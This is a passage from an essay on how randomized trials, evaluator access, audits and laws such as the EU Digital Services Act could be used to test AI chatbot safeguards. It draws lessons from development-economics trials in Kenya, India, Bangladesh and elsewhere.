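Deaton and Cartwright's main reason is that a cause produces its effect only when certain other conditions, which they call support factors, are present. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if there are also conditions such as faulty wiring and flammable material. Programs that pay families to send their children to school need schools that are nearby and adequately staffed. In 29 estimates from a range of countries, the effect of such payments on attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a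 rise of 38, and all but four were positive. Many countries have the necessary schools, so the direction of the effect is fairly predictable, but its size isn't.

The health-worry safeguard has support factors too. It suggests seeing a doctor, which helps only people who can afford one. It also depends on the chatbot remembering earlier conversations and on users not having another chatbot open that will reassure them.

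Repeating a trial doesn't necessarily show that its result will hold in a different setting. Deaton and Cartwright borrow an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which a chicken learns from long experience to expect food from the farmer every morning, until he wrings its neck at Christmas. The chicken didn't understand why the farmer was feeding it. Similarly, ten successful trials on chatbots that wait for a user to write would be weak evidence about an AI companion that starts conversations itself.

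Deaton and Cartwright write that they are "not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them." They explain that one trial can be enough to show that something can work somewhere, or to disprove a general claim. For example, if a company claims that its safeguards never drive users to a rival, one sound trial in which they do would refute the claim.

The economist Guido Imbens (2018) is more optimistic in his comments on their paper. He accepts that experiments are hard to run and can't answer every question, but he credits them, along with other careful ways of identifying causes, with making economics much more credible than it was before the mid-1980s. He worries that the criticism could lead economists to pay less attention to how they establish causes.

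Imbens's worry seems more pressing for AI safety now, because so few claims about how AI affects its users rest on experiments. Deaton and Cartwright's warning will matter more as trials accumulate and companies start to cite each other's results.

A company may also have to choose between a good trial from elsewhere and weaker evidence of its own. Allcott found that RCTs at other Opower sites, despite their bias, were a better guide than non-experimental estimates from the same site. Pritchett and Sandefur, in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, found the opposite for several policies in poor countries, including microcredit and migration programs. Which is better probably depends on whether people within a site differ more from each other than the sites do. For a new chatbot feature with a small effect, a rival's trial is likely to be the better guide, since estimates of the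 effects of Facebook ads from usage records were so inaccurate.

Bates's *A practical framework for evidence-informed policy* describes J-PAL's way of combining local and general evidence. It splits the question "will this program work here?" into smaller ones that need different evidence. Its example is a program that gives parents small incentives to immunize their children. Local data can show whether immunization rates are low and why. Studies from anywhere can show whether small incentives get people to do things they keep putting off. At the time, there were only two RCTs of immunization incentive programs but a great deal of rigorous evidence on this general behavior. Local monitoring can show whether the incentives reach the parents.

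A second company that wanted to copy the health-worry safeguard could use its own usage records to check whether its users have the pattern, and test accounts to check whether its detector works. It would need to rely on the first company's trial for only one finding, that people check less when a chatbot stops reassuring them.

Another company could also adjust the size of the effect for its own users. Suppose the safeguard prevented 12% of cases among adults and 4% among teenagers, and the two groups have the pattern equally often. The first company's trial was 90% adults, so the overall reduction was 11.2%. A company whose users are half teenagers should expect about 8%. This is better than copying the 11.2%, but it corrects only for differences that somebody has measured. Allcott made similar adjustments for the Opower households, and his predictions were still too high.

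### Evidence that readers can't see

The checks described so far rely on published numbers, but much of the evidence about AI risk is confidential. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, was redacted. Readers who haven't seen the confidential evidence have to decide how far to trust the people who have.

In an essay of September 2026, Cotra argued that evidence about risk should be public. Publishing it lets readers check an evaluator's work, but Cotra's further reason is that lasting safety will probably require technical standards for the whole industry, and people can't agree on standards if each company's evidence is known only to that company and its evaluator. Cotra also thinks that companies and commentators who talked about outsiders "verifying" safety claims were premature, because the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Outside investigators should instead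 work like scientists, coming up with hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal that goes much further, from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of the future of AI. Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to let everyone see roughly anything that an AI researcher could see.

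Another good reason for trusted private review, besides protecting secrets and users' privacy, is that a company would probably show an evaluator less if it had to publish whatever it showed. The public might then get a fully documented report on the least informative evidence. Drug regulators have long read trade secrets that they don't publish.

But regulators can demand documents, and medicine has much better methods than AI safety does. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An honest reviewer with excellent access can still misjudge what the evidence means, and if the evidence stays private, nobody else can notice the mistake.

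How much a reviewer's private verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how often that reviewer gives bad news. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard works. A strict reviewer approves 90% of safeguards that work and 10% of those that don't, while a lenient reviewer approves 95% and 60%.

| Verdict | Chance that the safeguard works, if the reviewer is strict | If the reviewer is lenient |
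|---|---|---|
| Approves | 90% | 61% |
| Rejects | 10% | 11% |

Readers learn little from the lenient reviewer's approval, but they learn almost as much from its rejection as from the strict reviewer's rejection. But readers don't know each reviewer's error rates, and can estimate them only from past verdicts that later events or published evidence showed to be right or wrong. They therefore need a good deal of public evidence before they can believe a private review.

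Cotra's side has the better argument about experiments on public products, because a company can safely release the counts. Some secrecy is hard to avoid in assessments of unreleased models, but a reviewer could publish a hash of the withheld evidence on the day of the report. If the company later released the evidence, anyone could check that it hadn't changed.

### A checklist for readers

The answers shouldn't be combined into a single score, because an excellent registration can't make up for an invalid comparison. A weak answer to any of the first four questions is a reason not to rely on the figure at all. If the list of experiments is incomplete, the published average is probably too high. If the answers about the choice of company, its effort or the age of the system are weak, the result may be right for that company at that time but shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere. If the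 evidence is private, the reader has to rely on the reviewer's track record.

| Question | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled random assignment? | The researchers, and the group sizes match the plan | The company, but outsiders recalculated the groups | The company, with no outside check |
| Did people receive the change? | Test accounts or volunteers confirm it | Only the company's logs confirm it | The report gives no figures |
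| When did the researchers choose the main outcome? | Before the trial, in a dated plan | Before the trial, with later changes that they explain | After they saw the results |
| How precise is the estimate? | Even the low end of the range would be worthwhile | The low end is above zero but too small to matter | The range includes both real benefit and real harm |
| Are all the experiments accounted for? | A public list gives every result | A list gives reasons for the missing results | There is no list |
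| Who chose the company and the feature? | Researchers chose several companies that differ | One company volunteered, and researchers chose the feature | One company volunteered and chose the feature |
| Did the company make a special effort? | The same staff and budget continued after the trial | Extra effort, which the report describes | The report doesn't mention staffing |
| Does the system still exist? | A repeat on the current version agrees | The model has changed, but the reason the safeguard worked still applies | The model and its users have both changed a great deal |
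| Can readers see the evidence? | Counts and code are public | A second reviewer saw the private evidence and agreed | Only the conclusion is public |

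## Scaling up from one experiment to general practice

If the results for the health-worry safeguard hold up, people will want to "scale" it, which could mean three things. The company could extend the safeguard from the trial to all its users. The company and its rivals could make lasting use of the finding. Or researchers could build many more partnerships like the one that produced it. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Kenya's government expanded a program nationwide without the features that had worked best, and American cities have dropped what they tested after successful trials.

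### Widening a program that worked

In small trials in several countries, extra teachers on short contracts had raised pupils' test scores cheaply. Contract teachers earn less than civil servants, and a school can decline to renew a bad teacher's contract. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the idea would still work when a government ran it.

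The trial covered 192 state primary schools across all eight of Kenya's provinces and ran from June 2010 to October 2011. The researchers randomly chose 64 schools to get a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and 64 to get one through the Ministry of Education. The other 64 got none. The charity and the ministry offered identical contracts. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, while the effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero.

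Differences between the teachers themselves explained little of this gap. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, which probably made teachers in the government's part of the trial doubt that their jobs depended on how well they taught. The ministry also paid its teachers later and visited its schools less often, though only the late pay was clearly associated with smaller gains. Bold and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative.

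The version that worked best combined higher pay with training for the committees of parents and staff that oversaw the teachers. It raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, although only 16 schools were assigned to it. The government didn't adopt the most successful versions nationally. It also gave the 18,000 teachers two-year contracts that schools couldn't renew, which removed one of the main reasons to expect contract teachers to work harder.

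An AI company could copy the Kenyan design to test whether a safeguard depends on special effort during the trial. The trial's engineers could maintain the detector for a randomly chosen half of the safeguard group, while the ordinary product team maintained it for the rest. If the safeguard worked only for the users whose detector the trial's engineers maintained, the company would find out before the launch.

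Scaling up went better in India but took much longer. Teaching at the Right Level, a method developed by the nonprofit Pratham, groups children by what they can already do instead of by age, then teaches each group basic reading or arithmetic. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes a series of randomized trials in which Pratham and economists tried to get the method into government schools.

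| Version | Who taught | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial classes in Mumbai and Vadodara, from 2001 | Young women from the community | Average scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations in the second year |
| Village reading classes in Uttar Pradesh, 2005–06 | Unpaid volunteers, outside school | Children who came learned to read, but few came |
| Training and materials in Bihar and Uttarakhand, 2008–10 | Government teachers in ordinary lessons | No gain |
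| A reserved hour each day in Haryana, 2012–13 | Government teachers, with supervisors who had practiced the method | Reading scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations |
| Short, intensive camps in Uttar Pradesh schools, 2013–14 | Pratham's staff and volunteers | Scores rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations |

Some of the government teachers in Bihar also taught the method at a summer camp, where the children improved, which suggested that the teachers were capable of using it. During the school year, when the method failed, the same teachers had gone back to the official syllabus. The researchers therefore concentrated on giving the method its own time in the school day, and the Haryana version worked. Unlike Kenya's ministry, the partners in India had time to find out why a version failed before they built the next one.

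No Lean Season, a program in northern Bangladesh, had better early results than either of these. Many poor families there go hungry in the months before the main harvest, when there is little farm work. The program offered them a small loan, enough for one person to travel elsewhere in the country to look for work. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in pilots with 1,292 households in 2008 and 5,764 in 2014, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale*, people in the families that the first trial helped ate 550 to 700 more calories a day, roughly an extra meal.

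In 2017 and 2018 the program expanded to more than 150,000 households a year, and the researchers randomized which villages could get the loans. The 2017 results were disappointing. In 2018 the loan offer raised migration by 12 points in the two pilot districts and had no effect in the new ones. An earlier draft of the paper, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (2022), put the average at 6 points.

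The researchers had deliberately left some villages without loans in areas where many people could get them. This let them check whether the extra migrants were competing with each other for jobs, and they found no sign of it. Changes in weather and family wealth didn't seem to explain the drop either. The most likely cause was the loan officers, whose employer judged them by how many loans they made.

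In a hypothetical village of 100 eligible households, 35 will send a migrant anyway, 30 will send one only with a loan, and 35 won't send one at all. If the loan officer reaches every household, migration rises by 30 points. But if the officer has time to make only 45 loans and starts with the 35 households that would send a migrant anyway, only 10 loans change anyone's plans, and migration rises by 10 points. The officer's record still looks perfect, because someone migrates from all 45 borrowing households. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that in 2018 loan officers reached families who would have migrated anyway nearly twice as often as families who needed the loan to go.

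Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons for closing the program in 2019. One was the 2017 result. The other was that the nonprofit had cut ties with the local organization that made the loans, over allegations that the organization had tried to bribe officials. An outside investigation couldn't confirm any bribe, but finding and training a new partner might have taken two years. So the program closed before anyone knew the 2018 results. Those results might not have changed the decision, since the program had no effect in the new districts.

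Closing No Lean Season still showed the value of testing at full size. The Global Innovation Fund, one of the program's funders, had made growth to 90,000 travel subsidies conditional on good results from a large trial. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had listed the program among its top charities. Without the 2017 trial, both might have kept supporting a program that no longer had much effect.

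Software avoids some of these problems, because the same code can run for a million users or a hundred million. But a detector tuned on English conversations may miss the same worry in Bengali, and a company can repeat the mistake made in Bangladesh when it sets targets. If it rewards the product team for the number of users who click a link to a therapist, the team will do best by showing the link to people who are already looking for a therapist. A company that launches the safeguard should withhold it from a random group of users for a few months and measure the effect again.

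### Which results organizations keep using

A successful trial can still leave practice unchanged. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 RCTs that American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, one of the two nudge units discussed earlier. Each trial tested a new or reworded message, such as a letter about an unpaid fine. From March 2021, the researchers contacted every city department involved to ask whether it had used any of the tested messages since its trial.

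They had done so in 27% of cases. These should have been easy cases, since the messages were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the evidence came from the city itself.

| What the researchers compared | Share of trials whose message the city used again |
|---|---|
| Result of the trial | 25% if negative, 25% if positive but not statistically significant, 30% if positive and significant |
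| Size of the effect | 17% in the lowest third, 38% in the highest |
| City employee who worked on the trial | 19% if the employee had left, 33% if still there |
| Kind of message | 12% if new, 67% if it changed one the city already sent |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. With 73 trials, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the evidence, so it doesn't prove that cities ignore results. But the expert forecasters surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had expected good results to matter much more, predicting that cities would adopt 47% of the messages with significant benefits and 11% of those without any.

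Inertia is the most likely reason that cities adopted changes to existing messages more often than new messages. If a city already mails a reminder every month, someone only has to change the wording. A message invented for a trial has no budget, schedule or person responsible for it once the trial ends, and cities mostly stopped sending these messages. The pattern was similar for online messages, so printing costs don't explain it. It also held when the researchers compared trials within the same city. City employees said the most useful help would be for their leaders to make adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least useful.

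If the cities had adopted every message that worked, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. They actually improved by about 0.9 points.

Evidence seemed to matter more in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local politicians. In one, 764 officials had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could trade them for the result of a study of early childhood programs. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, gave up more for larger studies, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results.

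The other experiment measured what mayors did. Researchers randomly invited about half of the 1,818 mayors in the study, all at a convention, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, where a presenter described trials showing that the letters get more people to pay. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points, but the invitation raised it by only about 4 points because most invited mayors didn't attend. Part of the effect may have come from the session's recommendation of the letters rather than from the evidence.

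These findings conflict less than they seem to. The American cities already knew their results but lacked a routine for acting on them. Many Brazilian mayors probably hadn't heard the evidence, and the policy was cheap and simple. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found that the session seemed to have more effect in cities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message. They also cite research on 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID, about a quarter of which reached more than a million people. The innovations that could use an existing distribution network did better.

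For an AI company, this suggests testing changes to things the product already does. The health-worry safeguard would be easier to keep because it alters a reply the chatbot would have given anyway. A new weekly check-in by trained counselors might help more, but it would need a permanent team, which the company might cut in its next reorganization. Researchers shouldn't test only what is easy to keep, or they'll end up like MineduLAB with its text messages. For a harder change, they could ask the company to decide before the trial who will run it afterward, who will pay and how large a benefit would justify keeping it.

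Other companies may be more like the Brazilian mayors. A short briefing for chatbot designers at rival companies would cost very little compared with the trial.

### What a standing body would need

J-PAL and IPA made it possible to run hundreds of trials without reinventing the method each time. IPA has 16 country offices and has completed or started more than 1,000 projects in over 60 countries. Its research staff can move from one project to another, so a ministry that has never run a trial can work with people who have run several. J-PAL trains officials and researchers, and raises money that academics can compete for. Its latest funding for trials of AI includes £2.75 million from a philanthropy and two governments (J-PAL, 2025). The American Economic Association's shared registry held more than 2,500 trials by the time Hjort and colleagues published their paper.

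A similar body for AI safety would need most of these things, plus a standard contract, an ethics committee that understands chatbots, and somewhere to hold data in escrow. Skilled staff would probably be harder to find than money, as they were in the trial of AI and laboratory work. If the body ran ten experiments at once with three people on each, it would need nearly as many employees as METR has now.

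The body also couldn't move staff around as freely as IPA does, because they might carry one company's secrets to another. It would need a separate team for each company and a few central staff who share methods between teams without seeing any secrets.

The most detailed proposal for new institutions comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want a nonprofit to act as an "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after several accounting scandals. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. Because they designed the proposal for audits, an accreditation scheme for experiments would need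 to check other skills, such as whether a group can randomize users correctly and keep a trial running for months.

Companies pay for some outside evaluation of AI. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Accenture, which Anthropic pays, is also the largest business user of Anthropic's programming tool. European rules for checking products, by contrast, rely on bodies with no commercial stake in what they assess.

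Another way to fund trials is a compulsory fee, like the one that supports the accounting board. American law makes listed companies pay that fee, and they can't withhold it after a bad inspection. If AI companies with combined revenue of $100 billion a year paid 0.01% of it, they would raise $10 million a year, enough for about five trials as expensive as the laboratory one. A compulsory fee requires a law, so charities could pay for the first few years, though their donors may have the conflicts of interest described earlier.

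A standing body would be especially useful for testing whether a result at one company holds at another. When No Lean Season expanded into neighboring districts, the families there had similar incomes, education and migration histories to those in the original districts, but the loans had no effect. Two chatbots with similar users could differ just as much, so a company shouldn't assume that a rival's safeguard will work on its own product.

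The best test would be to run the same experiment at several companies, with the same main outcome and definitions. If the safeguard reduces the harmful pattern by 10% at one company and does nothing at another, researchers would need about 1.2 million users at each company to detect the difference reliably, twice as many as for the original trial. A company with fewer users could still measure something more common, such as how often people ask for reassurance again after the safeguard's message appears. If the message doesn't reduce even these repeated requests, the company needn't wait for data on rarer outcomes.

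### Required access and voluntary partnership

A standing body would still need access to the companies. No leading AI company has to let outsiders run experiments on its users, but two sets of European rules and an American agreement give outsiders other kinds of access.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal right of the three. It covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large." A chatbot is covered only if the Commission has designated it or a service it belongs to. A national regulator can order these companies to give data to researchers it has vetted. The researchers must belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern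 serious risks to society in the EU, such as harm to mental health, or the company's efforts to reduce those risks. A company can object that a request would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must suggest an alternative.

Under the Commission's detailed rules of 2025, researchers can request data such as the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of its product. Researchers could therefore use Article 40 to obtain the results of a randomized experiment that a company has already run, but not to make the company run a new one or add a question about users' well-being.

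The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2025, as Constantin explains, the act has required developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm to test them against attack and assess the risks. Companies that sign the code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define what counts as appropriate in practice. It could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They suggest matching these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, none of which includes experiments on users.

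The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, has even less legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and its text allows that the steps may later become law. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor who doubted a safeguard could ask for a randomized test of it, but the steps announced so far don't include one.

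| | Who it covers | What outsiders get | Experiments on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platforms and search engines the EU has designated as very large | Data, by order of a regulator | Possibly results of the company's past tests, but no new ones |
| EU code of practice | AI developers that sign it | "Appropriate" access for testing models | None |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An auditor's assessment of internal controls | None promised |

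The best argument for requiring access is that the most careless companies won't volunteer it. A legal duty would also protect a company that finds a problem, because its competitors would have to look for the same problem and publish what they found. A company couldn't end its obligations after a bad report or a change of chief executive. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework," given how that has gone in other industries.

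The best argument for voluntary partnership is that a good experiment takes months of cooperation that no law can specify. Engineers have to report bugs that nobody else would notice, and managers have to leave the control group alone when sales fall. Kenya's ministry used the same contract as the charity and saw no benefit. A company acting under a court order could comply only on paper, as the health officials in Rajasthan did, and its lawyers might tell staff not to volunteer any information.

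Legal requirements and voluntary partnerships suit different tasks. A law could require every large AI company to list the randomized tests it runs on users and to give vetted researchers the results that bear on safety. Companies already have these data, and the list would make it harder for them to publish only the flattering tests. New experiments are probably better left to companies that volunteer, with some reward for taking part. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require audits of the AI companies they buy from, and a government could similarly favor suppliers that allow outside experiments.

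A duty to disclose tests could also discourage companies from measuring harm, since they can't be made to disclose data they never collected. The law would therefore need to specify a few outcomes, such as signs of self-harm or emotional dependence, that companies must measure whenever they test a major change to how their chatbots talk to people.
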